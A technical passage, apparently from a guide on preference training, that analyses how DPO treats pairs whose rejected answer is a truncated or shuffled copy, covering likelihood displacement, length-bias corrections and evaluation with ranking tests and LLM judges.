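| "it" in "Set it" | After a mention of the plant | Before any mention of it in the answer |
| "Finally" | Before the last step | Before the third of four sentences |
| "Then" | After the choice of pot | After the watering |
| End token | After the watering | After the loosening of the roots |

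The first word of each answer follows the same text, the prompt. DPO therefore pushes the logit of "Choose" up and that of "Set" down equally strongly, as it did with "Set" and the early end token in the truncated pair. At later positions the contexts differ, and the result depends on how well the model can tell them apart.

The word "it" in "Set it" might have a probability of 0.6 in the original and 0.1 in the shuffled copy. The loss pushes a word's logit up in the chosen answer and down in the rejected one, each time by 1 minus the word's probability, so "it" is pushed up by 0.4 in the original and down by 0.9 in the shuffled copy. If the model treats the two places as different, it can learn that "it" needs something to refer to. If it treats them as the same, the net push is −0.5, and the model becomes less likely to write "it" after "Set" anywhere, even in the original. "Fingers" might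 have a probability of 0.95 in both places, so its two pushes would cancel.

The same arithmetic suggests that shuffled pairs disturb stopping less than truncated pairs with an end token. In the shuffled copy, the end token may be likely after "Finally, water it until some drains out of the bottom", even though more text follows. Suppose its probability is 0.5 there and 0.3 at the actual end of the copy. If the model could again only shift the logit of the end token everywhere at once, the total push would be −0.15, compared with −0.93 for the truncated pair. Keeping the last sentence in place, as some repairs for shuffled negatives do, should reduce the effect further.

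We can't tell from this whether the model learns about order from the words that account for most of the difference, because they include the pronouns and connecting words that can serve as shortcut cues. After a builder repairs those cues, more of the difference should come from content words, such as "new pot" appearing before anyone has chosen one, and from smaller changes spread over many tokens. A researcher could check this by adding up the log-ratio differences token by token on a few hundred pairs.

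The coherence scorers in earlier sections had an easier task than DPO because a scorer can read the whole text before producing one number, whereas DPO must express the preference through the probabilities of individual words. Huang and colleagues found that, on ordinary summary preferences, DPO was less accurate than a separate reward model at identifying the preferred summary in new pairs, across three model sizes and four random seeds. They suspect this is partly because their reward model's loss applies only at the end token, while the DPO loss applies to every token. Good results from a scorer trained on shuffled text therefore don't guarantee good results from DPO on the same pairs.

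### Pairs that the model already ranks correctly

Even GPT-2 medium ranked the original above the shuffled version for about nine in ten newspaper articles, so a newer model probably has little to learn about ranking from many shuffled pairs. DPO still gives these pairs the same starting weight as any other pair, 0.5.

In the first section's invented example, the intact repotting answer started with a log-probability lead of 15. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the weight falls to 0.1 only when that lead reaches 37. By contrast, the loss that Yang and colleagues used for omissions in translation would be zero from the start with a required lead of 2, so training on the pair would have no effect.

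The likelihood check for shuffled negatives makes this more common. If a builder runs the check with the reference model, that model already ranks every pair that passes correctly, and DPO only widens the existing gap between the two answers. Scoring with a different model leaves some pairs that the reference model gets wrong, but a builder has to read those carefully because the shuffled order may be just as good.

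A wider lead could still help or harm the model, but only by changing how it answers new prompts. The shuffled text in the example already had a probability of $e^{-75}$, so making that exact text even less likely has no visible effect by itself.

### Why the good answer can lose probability too

Because the margin is a difference, it can grow while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the intact repotting answer from −60 to −65, making it about 150 times less likely, and lowers that of the shuffled copy from −75 to −90. The log-ratios are −5 and −15, so the margin is 1.0 and the loss is 0.31. This loss is lower than in the first section's example, where the intact answer became more likely.

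Researchers call this *likelihood displacement*, and it is common. Huang and colleagues saw the log-ratios of both chosen and rejected summaries generally fall during DPO. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) cites seven papers that report DPO failing to promote chosen answers effectively, including those by Razin and colleagues and by Pal and colleagues.

Cho and colleagues trace the problem to the rejected answer's influence on the loss. In their example, the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. If the rejected answer stays at 0.1, the chosen one can rise to at most 0.9. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that adds only 0.08 to the margin. If instead the chosen answer falls to 0.04 and the rejected one to 0.0001, the margin grows by 0.46. Lowering the rejected answer's probability can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, even if the chosen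 answer never becomes more likely.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, reach a similar conclusion from the gradient. They show that the loss is more sensitive to the probability of the rejected answer than to that of the chosen one, by a factor of

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

For the intact repotting answer and its shuffled copy, this ratio would be about three million at the start of training. But it measures sensitivity to the probabilities themselves, and a very small change in a tiny probability can change its logarithm a lot. Training changes logits, and Yan and colleagues show in an appendix that the token-level gradients of the two answers are on the same scale. The lack of a lower limit on the rejected log-probability is therefore a stronger argument than the huge ratio.

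Yan and colleagues think that the chosen answer loses probability because the two answers often share tokens and patterns. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair. They demonstrated this in a small artificial model with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses first became more likely, then less likely, while responses that never appeared in the training pairs gained probability.

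The algebra above suggests that the risk differs for each kind of damaged answer:

| Rejected answer | Where the chosen answer can lose probability |
|---|---|
| Truncated, no end token | Hardly anywhere, since the loss has no term from the rejected answer |
| Truncated, with an end token | Mainly at its own final end token |
| Shuffled | Potentially at every word, but most at pronouns, connecting words and first words of sentences |

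For a truncated pair, the loss also doesn't keep the probability of the prefix from changing. The prefix's log-ratios in the two answers cancel whatever their value, so its probability can drift as training on other tokens changes the model.

The shuffled pair looks most at risk because its rejected answer contains every word of the chosen one. If the model treats a word alike in both places, the net push on that word is its probability in the shuffled copy minus its probability in the original. The push is downward whenever the word fits the original better, so the words that best mark good order are the most likely to be pushed down.

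But similarity between the answers may not be harmful in itself. Lai and colleagues also made a set of pairs without asking GPT-4.1 to keep its edits small. The average similarity of the two replies fell from 37% to 22%, and DPO did slightly worse with this set. Average output length rose from 17.8 to 19.2 tokens, and repetition rose from 4.13% to 4.57%. However, chosen replies were also 50% longer than rejected ones, up from 27%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity. Nobody seems to have tracked the probability of the chosen answer on shuffled pairs.

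How likely the rejected answer was before training may also matter. Yan and colleagues trained two models on math problems, using chosen answers from the larger one, Baichuan2-33B. When the rejected answers also came from that model, the share of test answers with full marks rose from 32.2% to 37.1% for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 44.5% to 47.5% for the larger one. When they came from another company's model, the smaller model's share fell to 28.3% and the larger one's stayed at 44.5%.

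They attribute this to the unfamiliar answers starting with a lower probability, which then collapses sooner. A shuffled copy of a model's own answer is hard to classify as familiar or unfamiliar, because the wording is the model's own but the model would rarely write the sentences in that order. The experiment included no damaged copies, so we can't tell from it whether wording or order matters more.

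### Changes to the loss that protect the good answer

The simplest safeguard is to add ordinary supervised training on the chosen answer, with a weight $\alpha$. For both kinds of pair, this steadily raises the probability of every word in the chosen answer. In a truncated pair, it also raises the probability of the final end token, which is the part most at risk.

The weight $\alpha$ on the supervised loss is hard to choose. Cho and colleagues note that with the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the supervised loss pushes on the chosen answer at least ten times as strongly as the DPO loss does. The model may then move far from the reference model. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that Ant Group's Ling Team used a much smaller weight of 0.05 in one phase of DPO training. If $\beta$ is 0.1, this weight makes the two pushes equal at the start of training. The DPO push then fades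 while the supervised push stays constant.

DPO-Positive, a method by Pal and colleagues that Cho and colleagues analyze, adds a penalty only when the chosen answer falls below its starting probability. Inside the sigmoid, it subtracts

$$\lambda \cdot \max\big(0,\; -\beta\,\rho(y_w)\big)$$

from the margin, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. In the shuffled example with log-ratios of −5 and −15, a $\lambda$ of 2 would cancel the whole margin of 1.0.

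The penalty would work less well on truncated pairs, because it depends on the total log-probability of the whole answer. Suppose the prefix's log-probability stays the same, the continuation's rises by 4 and the final end token's falls by 3. The chosen answer is then still likelier than at the start of training, so there is no penalty, even though the model now stops at the right place far less often. Cho and colleagues also object that the penalty doesn't limit how much training can reduce the loss by making the rejected answer less likely.

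Their own method, Bounded-DPO, does set a limit. It replaces the rejected answer's probability under the trained model with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

Even if the trained model gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, the mixture still includes the reference model's share. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, lowering the rejected answer's probability can therefore add at most 0.07 to the margin. The empty gain from the mid-sentence cut would shrink from 1.0 to 0.07.

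For a dataset with a single pair, Cho and colleagues also prove that the chosen answer's probability can't fall below $1 - \lambda$ times its starting value, provided the loss falls at every step. The guarantee covers the whole answer, so the end token could still become less likely if the probabilities of other tokens rose enough to offset it. They developed the method for preference pairs in general, and whether it helps with damaged copies is unknown.

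Several of these changes stop the shared prefix from cancelling in truncated pairs, because it cancels only if the loss treats it identically in both answers. Yan and colleagues propose separate values of $\beta$ for the chosen and rejected answers, and got their best results on poems with 0.1 and about 0.08. In a truncated pair, this would leave about 0.02 times the prefix's log-ratio in the margin, which would push the prefix's probability up slightly. TD-DPO's half weights would push it up more. Dividing by length, as SimPO does, also prevents the prefix from cancelling.

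For shuffled pairs, the most direct way to protect good sentences is to leave most of their tokens out of the loss. The Ling Team did something similar to improve formatting, using pairs with identical reasoning but different formatting. They masked everything except the formatting so that DPO wouldn't penalize valid reasoning in the rejected answers. Scores rose on all seven benchmarks they list, including from 57.1 to 63.7 on Chinese university entrance exam questions. They don't report results without the mask, so the gains may come from the extra training rather than the mask.

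A similar mask for shuffled pairs might keep only the first few words after each changed transition between sentences. TD-DPO's automatic text comparison would select the wrong tokens, because it matches long stretches that the two answers share. In the repotting pair, it would match the sentences about choosing the pot and easing the plant out, which appear in that order in both answers. It would then treat the planting and watering sentences as errors and double the push against all their words, although only their positions are wrong.

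A hand-made mask that limits training to the words right after each transition might teach the model to avoid a misplaced "Finally" or "it" and little else. The mask also misses evidence of bad order that appears later in a sentence, such as a reference to a pot that nobody has chosen yet.

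## Length bias when the rejected answer is a shortened copy

The chosen answer is longer in every truncated pair, so the model may learn a *length bias*, a preference for longer answers that their quality doesn't explain. The strength of this bias depends on the loss and the rest of the training data.

Suppose a builder has 600 ordinary preference pairs, and the chosen answer is longer in 330 (55%) of them. Adding 400 truncated pairs raises this to 730 of 1,000 pairs (73%). To offset this, the builder could add 400 *counter-pairs*, in which a concise, complete answer beats a padded one. The chosen answer would then be longer in 730 of 1,400 pairs (52%).

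Chosen answers can still be longer on average when they are the longer answer in only half of the pairs. If the chosen answer is 4 tokens longer on average in ordinary pairs and 100 tokens longer in truncated ones, it is longer by an average of about 42 tokens across the first 1,000 pairs. Adding counter-pairs with 50 tokens of padding in the rejected answer would reduce that average to 16. Each counter-pair would need 106 tokens of padding to bring it to zero.

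### How much longer DPO makes answers

DPO can turn a small difference in length between chosen and rejected answers into a large increase in the length of a model's output. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two sets of human preferences. The chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7 in a set of assistant conversations, and 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of Reddit summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data, and a smaller $\beta$ made them longer still.

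The data's slight preference for longer answers is unlikely to explain a doubling by itself. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) also attributes it to the loss. DPO sums log-ratios over all tokens, so a longer chosen answer has more terms that can increase the margin.

One experiment tested the effect of length with two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The chosen answer was always the longer one in the first subset and always the shorter one in the second. A 13-billion-parameter model was trained separately on each. Its average score on five benchmarks was 49.7% before preference training, 51.0% after training on the pairs with longer chosen answers, and 52.0% after training on all of UltraFeedback. With only shorter chosen answers, the average dropped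 to 40.6%, and the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, fell from 37.2% to 6.0%.

The subset with longer chosen answers is the closest published substitute for a dataset of only truncated pairs, although the two answers in each pair differ in much more than length. Training on it didn't ruin the model, but these benchmarks mostly check for correct answers and would hardly detect padding. The collapse after training on the other subset suggests that correcting a length bias with too many pairs whose chosen answer is shorter can also harm the model.

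Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, give a different explanation. They show that the loss is more sensitive to the probability of the less likely answer, which is usually the longer one. Their derivation gives the same ratio as Yan and colleagues' and has the same weakness. Their measurements are more convincing. They report that DPO made answers 10% to 40% longer across six models, although one model's answers became shorter on one of the two test sets.

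The problem persists in recent work. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, trained models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each of 10,461 comparisons. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time. After DPO, a model with 0.5 billion parameters gave answers 96 tokens longer than the reference model's, and one with 8 billion gave answers 68 tokens longer.

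They also tested several corrections. They measured output length and how well each trained model's log-ratios predicted people's choices on new pairs. The "gap" in this table is the accuracy on pairs that differ clearly in length minus the accuracy on the other pairs. A positive gap suggests that the model relies on length, and a negative gap suggests that it has begun to favor the shorter answer.

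| Training | Tokens, 0.5B | Gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | Gap, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.13 | 378 | 0.09 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.04 | 317 | −0.04 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.09 | 383 | 0.06 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 0.02 | 344 | 0.03 |

R-DPO, the correction by Park and colleagues, removed most of the added length but overcorrected, creating a preference for shorter answers. SamPO, by Lu and colleagues, made the smaller model's answers even longer than DPO did. In Lu and colleagues' own tests, SamPO cut answers to assistant prompts from 250 tokens to 113 but lengthened Reddit summaries from 54 tokens to 70. BA-DPO, the paper's own method, removed about half the added length and left a gap close to zero.

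R-DPO is also sensitive to its settings. Ferrara and colleagues used a quarter of the published penalty strength because the full strength cut the smaller model's answers to 138 tokens. It also raised the share of answers with Markdown formatting to 70%, compared with 62% under DPO. The training pressure had apparently shifted from length to formatting.

### What each correction does to a truncated pair

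These corrections were designed for ordinary preference pairs, in which two different answers happen to differ in length. In a truncated pair, the extra tokens in the chosen answer are the content missing from the rejected one. The formulas show how each correction would treat those tokens.

In this example, the chosen answer has 200 tokens, including its end token. The truncated copy keeps the first 99 and adds its own end token, for a total of 100. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes a token's log-probability up or down, before multiplying by the pair's weight, in units of $\beta$ ($\beta/200$ for SimPO).

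| Loss | Each prefix token | Each later token of the chosen answer | Early end token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| R-DPO and BA-DPO | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Length-desensitized DPO, half discount | 0 | +1 for the first, then +0.5 | −1 |
| SamPO, on average | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| SimPO | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| POET | 0 | +1 for the first, then 0 | −1 |

**R-DPO.** Park and colleagues add a term to the margin $m$ that grows with the difference in length. The weight of a pair becomes

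$$\sigma\big(-m - \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a difference of 100 tokens, the starting weight falls from 0.50 to $\sigma(-1)$, or 0.27. The added term doesn't contain the model's probabilities, so the direction of the update stays the same. Park and colleagues compare it to a separate learning rate for each pair.

R-DPO would therefore still lower the probability of the early end token and raise that of the missing content, but less strongly. An ordinary pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter would start at 0.73, so such pairs would gain influence in a mixed dataset. But the correction treats all extra length alike, so it reduces whatever the model learns from truncated pairs about completeness and about length by the same factor.

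In **BA-DPO**, Ferrara and colleagues also change only the weight, but they learn the size of the correction from the data. They add a bias parameter $\theta$ to the margin when the chosen answer is longer and subtract it when the rejected answer is longer. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, $\theta$ settled at about 0.8, which would give the truncated pair a starting weight of 0.31.

If the dataset contained only truncated pairs with large cuts, the long answer would always be the preferred one and $\theta$ would grow without limit. The weights would shrink toward zero, and the model would stop learning from the pairs. BA-DPO can also learn a separate parameter for each annotator, but treating the truncation rule as another annotator wouldn't help, because the rule always labels the long answer as preferred.

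The correction would not apply to small cuts. Removing only the last sentence of the repotting answer makes the original about 1.2 times as long as the copy, which is below the ratio of 1.5 that counts as long in these experiments.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that if all annotators favor some feature equally, the labels can't show whether the feature deserves reward or the annotators are biased. For example, annotators might prefer long answers because they are better or just because they are long. Truncated pairs are an extreme case, because the longer answer is always the more complete one. A better formula can't separate length from completeness without other data or a decision by the builder.

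SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length. Suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected copy keeps the first 100. Each prefix token then has a weight of 1/200 in the chosen answer and 1/100 in the rejected one, so its net push is −1/200. Each later token appears only in the chosen answer and gets +1/200. SimPO would therefore push the good first half down as hard as it pushes the missing half up. If the copy kept only 50 tokens, the push on each prefix token would be −3/200, three times as strong as the push on each later token.

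The pair wouldn't lose its influence quickly either, because SimPO subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the difference between the two scores. Suppose $\beta$ is 2, $\gamma$ is 1, and the average log-probability per token is −1.0 for the complete answer and −1.2 for the shortened copy. The difference between the scores is 0.4, and subtracting $\gamma$ makes it −0.6. The pair's weight is then 0.65, more than DPO's starting weight, even though the model already favors the complete answer.

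SimPO can also lead to incomplete answers when the training data isn't truncated. In one experiment by Lu and colleagues with assistant conversations, the model trained with SimPO averaged under 15 tokens per output, and it replied "Sure!" where the preferred answer offered to give the links. But when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on UltraFeedback, SimPO's answers were only slightly shorter than DPO's.

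**Length-desensitized DPO.** Liu and colleagues reduce the influence of *surplus tokens*, the ones by which the longer answer exceeds the shorter. If $n$ is the length of the shorter answer and $p_i$ the probability of token $i$, they replace the log-probability of the longer answer with

$$\sum_{i \le n} \log p_i \;+\; d \sum_{i > n} \log p_i$$

where $d$ lies between 0 and 1. In ordinary pairs this works well. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it shortened answers on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions, from 393 tokens to 308. The win rate after a correction for length rose from 40.2% to 44.0%.

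In the truncated pair, the surplus tokens are content that the copy lacks, except for the last, which is the full answer's end token. The discount would halve the push toward writing these tokens but leave the push against stopping early at full strength. The early end token would then account for a larger share of the update, which would worsen the stopping problem from the previous section.

Liu and colleagues got their best results with $d$ between 0.3 and 0.6 for models already trained on instructions. Results were worse at $d = 0$, so they conclude that some of the surplus text carries real preferences. In a truncated pair, nearly all of the surplus text should do so, and a builder would therefore want to discount it little or not at all.

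SamPO gives the two sums the same number of terms by sampling as many tokens from the longer answer as the shorter one has. If it samples without replacement, it uses all 100 tokens of the truncated copy but only a random 100 of the 200 in the chosen answer. Each token in the shared prefix therefore always counts in the rejected answer but has only a 50% chance of counting in the chosen one.

The prefix no longer cancels, and its average push is −0.5. The proportions are the same as in SimPO, so SamPO would also make the good beginning of the answer less likely. The random draw also adds noise, because on any one step about half of the prefix tokens cancel exactly and the rest get the full downward push.

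Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, leave the loss unchanged and cut both answers to the length of the shorter one. Their method, Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training (POET), is meant to focus training on the opening of an answer, where the model is least certain and a mistake can affect everything after it. On ordinary data, it raised one DPO model's length-corrected win rate from 13.9% to 29.5%, though gains for the stronger models were one to five points.

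Trimming a truncated pair to equal length would remove nearly all of the difference between the two answers. The chosen answer would keep the 99 shared tokens and the next word, such as "Set", while the rejected answer would have the same 99 tokens and an end token. The pair would then compare only that next word with stopping. If the program adds end tokens only after trimming, or the rejected answer was built without one, the two answers are identical and the model learns nothing from them.

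Xiao and colleagues assume that the part they cut from the longer answer matters little to the comparison. They tested this by having a model finish the cut answer and scoring the result against the shorter answer, which they left intact. The original ranking held in 91% to 98.5% of cases. This supports the assumption for ordinary pairs, but a pair whose rejected answer is a truncated copy breaks it by design, because the two answers differ only after the cut.

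### Shuffled pairs escape almost all of this

The two answers in a shuffled pair have the same length, so R-DPO adds nothing to the margin and BA-DPO has no length difference to correct for. There are also no surplus tokens for length-desensitized DPO to down-weight or for POET to cut. SamPO samples every token from both answers, which makes it the same as ordinary DPO. SimPO divides both answers' log-probabilities by the same number, so length gives neither an advantage.

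Small differences in length can remain. A repair that replaces "it" with "the plant" in only one answer changes its length by a token, and some tokenizers split a word differently at the start of a text. Builders can check for both by counting tokens.

However, shuffled pairs don't correct a dataset's length bias. If the builder in the opening example added 400 shuffled pairs instead of counter-pairs, the chosen answer would also be longer in 52% of the 1,400 pairs, but it would be shorter in only 19% and equal in length in the rest. Among pairs that differ in length, the chosen answer would still be the longer one 73% of the time.

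### When both answers lose their endings

Cutting both answers has a very different effect from cutting only the rejected one. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, kept only the first part of each answer in several preference datasets and trained models on what was left. They tested reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. They also trained models with DPO and measured their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Here are the results for one dataset, in percent:

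| Share of each answer kept | RewardBench, overall | RewardBench, chat | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.85 | 80.73 | 24.90 |
| 50% | 75.88 | 73.18 | 25.19 |
| 40% | 76.35 | 70.39 | 24.85 |
| 33% | 70.00 | 58.66 | 23.51 |
| 25% | 69.92 | 59.78 | 21.13 |

Keeping only 40% of every answer slightly improved the overall RewardBench score and barely changed the DPO result. When only 25% was kept, however, DPO did no better than the starting model, which had a win rate of 21.45% without any preference training.

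Large changes in opposite directions also cancel out in the overall score. At 40%, accuracy on chat fell by ten points while accuracy on reasoning rose by eleven. Among the other datasets, the overall score on UltraFeedback fell steadily, from 73.9% with full answers to 63.6% with a quarter of each. On human-written forum answers it fell only from 70.1% to 67.1%, so the pattern isn't just due to how language models write.

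Qi and colleagues conclude that the signs of a better answer are concentrated near its beginning. They also compared a DPO model with its reference model token by token and found the largest differences in the opening tokens. Xiao and colleagues had models complete answers that had been cut off at various points, and similarly found that most of the difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers was already present after a fairly short opening.

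This makes sense for ordinary pairs, because a reader can often tell from the first sentence that an answer misunderstands the question. It doesn't work for a defect that appears only near the end, such as a missing last step or a final paragraph that contradicts an earlier one. If someone keeps only the first 40% of the repotting answer and of a copy without the watering step, the two excerpts are identical and the mistake is gone. The same happens with a shuffled copy in which only the last two sentences are swapped.

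Builders should therefore not use rule-made pairs with late defects in any pipeline that shortens both answers. Such pipelines include POET and the training software, described earlier, that truncates answers by accident. The length limit should leave room for the defect and the text around it.

The findings also give a reason to use truncated negatives. If ordinary preference data mostly teaches a model how to begin an answer, pairs that differ only after the cut could teach what that data doesn't. Qi and colleagues warn that training on shortened answers may improve benchmark scores while moving models further from what people want. Their results don't show whether DPO can teach good endings, though. The models may have changed little in their later tokens because the data provided little training signal there.

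### Pairs that separate length from completeness

No correction to the loss can fully remove length bias, so the safest approach is to build pairs in which the complete answer isn't always the longer one. The designs below are proposals, and no published experiment seems to have compared them on truncated answers.

The first is to fill the gap that a cut leaves. The complete repotting answer has 60 tokens, including the end token. This copy lacks the watering step but also has 60:

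> Choose a pot slightly wider than the old one and put some fresh soil in it. Then ease the plant out of its old pot and loosen the roots with your fingers. Finally, set it in the new pot and fill the gaps with soil. Your plant will look lovely in its new home.

With the filler added, a model can no longer identify the rejected answer by its length. But it could learn to avoid cheerful closing remarks and ignore the missing step. Adding similar remarks to some chosen answers would weaken this cue, but it would also teach the model to write them. The filler also needs variety, so the builder will probably need a language model to write it, which takes more compute than applying a rule. Token counts should come from the tokenizer of the model being trained.

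Replacing a sentence in the middle leaves the ending alone. The builder could swap the planting step for a sentence with the same number of tokens:

> Choose a pot slightly wider than the old one and put some fresh soil in it. Then ease the plant out of its old pot and loosen the roots with your fingers. Plants in bright rooms often need a little more attention in spring. Finally, water it until some drains out of the bottom.

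Both answers now end with the same sentence, so training on this pair should affect when the model stops much less than training on a truncated pair would. But the new sentence interrupts the instructions, so the copy is less coherent as well as incomplete. A model could learn to reject the copy for the odd remark about bright rooms rather than for the missing step of putting the plant in its new pot. A more relevant replacement would reduce this problem, but it might also supply part of the missing step, so someone has to check for that.

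The builder can also match lengths without writing filler. They sample two good answers to the same prompt, one of 100 tokens and one of 170, and cut the second to about 100 at the end of a sentence. The complete short answer becomes the chosen answer, and the truncated long one becomes the rejected answer. However, the two texts no longer share a prefix, so they can differ in tone, accuracy and much else, and the model may learn any of these differences. The builder also has to check that the short answer is complete.

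Counter-pairs go further and make the rejected answer longer than the chosen one. The simplest kind adds a closing remark to a complete answer and rejects the padded version, which reverses a truncated pair. The two answers are identical up to the end of the watering step, where the chosen one stops and the rejected one continues. At that point, DPO pushes the probability of the end token up and the probability of the padding's first word down.

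We can calculate the effect on stopping by again making the extreme assumption that training can only shift the end token's logit everywhere at once. If the end token has a probability of 0.9 both after the watering step and after the closing remark, the push is +1.00 after the watering step and −0.10 after the closing remark, for a total of +0.90. The truncated pair with an early end token had a total of −0.93, so one counter-pair would almost cancel it. A model that can distinguish finished from unfinished answers could learn from both pairs to stop when it has covered the prompt and not before.

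This kind of counter-pair teaches brevity, because both answers are complete. A pair meant to teach completeness rather than length should have a rejected answer that is longer than the chosen one but incomplete. Adding "Repotting is a satisfying job for a quiet afternoon." to the padded copy above brings it to 70 tokens, ten more than the complete answer, and it still doesn't mention watering.

The builder can make three rejected copies of one answer, all without the watering step: one of 50 tokens with no filler, one of 60 with one filler remark, and one of 70 with two. If the builder uses equal numbers of each, a model that used only length could do no better than chance, but filler would still be a cue in two thirds of the pairs.

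Counter-pairs take the most work of these designs to get right. A long answer may contain something useful that looks like padding, so each pair needs a check that the shorter answer is better. Many automatic judges are unreliable for this check because they score padded answers higher. Adding too many counter-pairs can also shorten the model's answers until they leave things out, or do worse damage, as the experiment with only shorter chosen answers suggests. The builder should track both the average length difference and the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is longer while adding counter-pairs.

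Shuffled pairs can serve as a control. The builder makes one set of truncated pairs and one set of shuffled pairs from the same good answers, then trains a separate copy of the model on each. If only the model trained on truncated pairs writes longer answers, truncation is probably the cause, not DPO or the choice of prompts. The comparison requires a second training run and answers whose order matters. It also can't show whether the added text makes the answers more complete, because the shuffled copies contain every step.

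## How to test whether order and completeness were learned

An easy test after training is to shuffle or truncate new answers the same way as in the training pairs and count how often the model ranks the intact answer higher. A high score is weak evidence that the model learned order and completeness, because the new pairs contain the same shortcut cues. A model that learned only to avoid answers that open with "Set it" or have an early end token will also pass.

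Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, found a cue of this kind in RewardBench's math problems, where the chosen answers all give the final result in a LaTeX box and the rejected ones all give it under the heading "Answer". When they swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, ranking accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The accuracy of a model that relied only on the format would have fallen to nearly zero, so the reward models had learned some mathematics too, but the original score couldn't show how much.

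Accuracy on DPO pairs can also be high when the model still often leaves out steps. Training software usually counts a pair as correct if its margin is positive, and the margin only measures change from the reference model. Suppose the reference model stops after the planting step of the repotting answer with probability 0.5 and goes on to the watering step with probability 0.5. After training, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and everything else unchanged, the margin is 0.1 × (0.34 + 0.51) = 0.085, so the pair counts as correct even though the model still leaves out the watering in three of every ten answers that reach that point.

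### Ranking a text is different from writing one

In translation research, a *minimal pair* is often a correct translation and a copy with one deliberate error. In *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) tested whether English–German systems that give the correct translation a higher probability also avoid the error in their own translations.

They chose two errors that these systems almost never make: replacing a noun with *Ding* ("thing"), and using the genitive after prepositions that need the dative. They also chose two that the systems do make, dropping the prefix *un-* and leaving out a clause. Their example of a missing clause stops halfway through the sentence, like a truncated negative. They compared average log-probabilities per token, so the copy gained no advantage just from being shorter.

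The table gives the percentage of pairs that the systems ranked correctly. The distilled models are small models trained on the large models' output.

| Error | Human translations, large | Human translations, distilled | Machine translations, large | Machine translations, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thing" for a noun | 99.1 | 94.7 | 99.9 | 98.7 |
| Wrong genitive | 95.4 | 91.2 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
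| Missing *un-* | 94.0 | 78.3 | 96.7 | 93.9 |
| Missing clause | 75.5 | 71.3 | 87.7 | 86.3 |

The distilled models gave the wrong genitive a higher probability in almost 9% of pairs when the originals were human translations, even though machine translations very rarely contain this error. Human translations differ from what these models would write, and a model's probabilities for unfamiliar text predict its own output poorly. Most of the false alarms disappeared when Vamvas and Sennrich built the pairs from machine translations instead.

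So a model can misrank a pair without making the error when it writes. For preference training, it matters more that a model can rank every pair correctly and still leave things out. The researchers didn't test this directly, but the repotting example above shows how it can happen. A ranking test also covers only a few fixed texts, while a model can omit the watering step in many different wordings.

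For missing clauses, accuracy rose by 12 to 15 points just because the originals changed, while the models stayed the same. A builder should therefore use the same test pairs before and after training, and make them by damaging good answers that the model wrote itself.

### Judges that overlook missing content

The better test is to score answers that the model writes. Scoring many answers usually means using another language model as a *judge*, which scores an answer or picks the better of two. Judges, too, make mistakes with damaged text.

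A 2023 study by He and colleagues tested learned metrics for blind spots. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) did the same for language models used as judges. The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo answer 500 prompts and then damage its answers in 22 ways, and people checked the results. Among the 1,884 damaged answers, 71 had errors in chronology, 91 had errors in coherence, 69 lacked an important fact and 100 did less than the prompt asked.

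When GPT-4-Turbo scored answers one at a time, it failed to lower the score for 57% to 86% of the damaged long-form answers, depending on the instructions. It did worse with a detailed rubric. The published results cover broad groups of errors, so they don't show how many missing facts or chronology errors it caught. GPT-4-Turbo is also more than two years old.

The study included 516 harmless rewrites, without which an overly strict judge would have looked excellent. Given a reference answer, Llama-3-70B missed at most 5% of the damaged answers in any group, but it also withheld a perfect score from 87% of the harmless rewrites.

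#### Omissions in clinical notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, give the most detailed evidence on omissions. They studied judges that compare a doctor's note with the transcript of the consultation. They listed the facts in each transcript, corrected a note so that it contained them, and then damaged copies of the note. This produced 293 pairs of corrected and damaged notes in which the damaged note lacked a fact, and 202 in which it had an added or altered fact.

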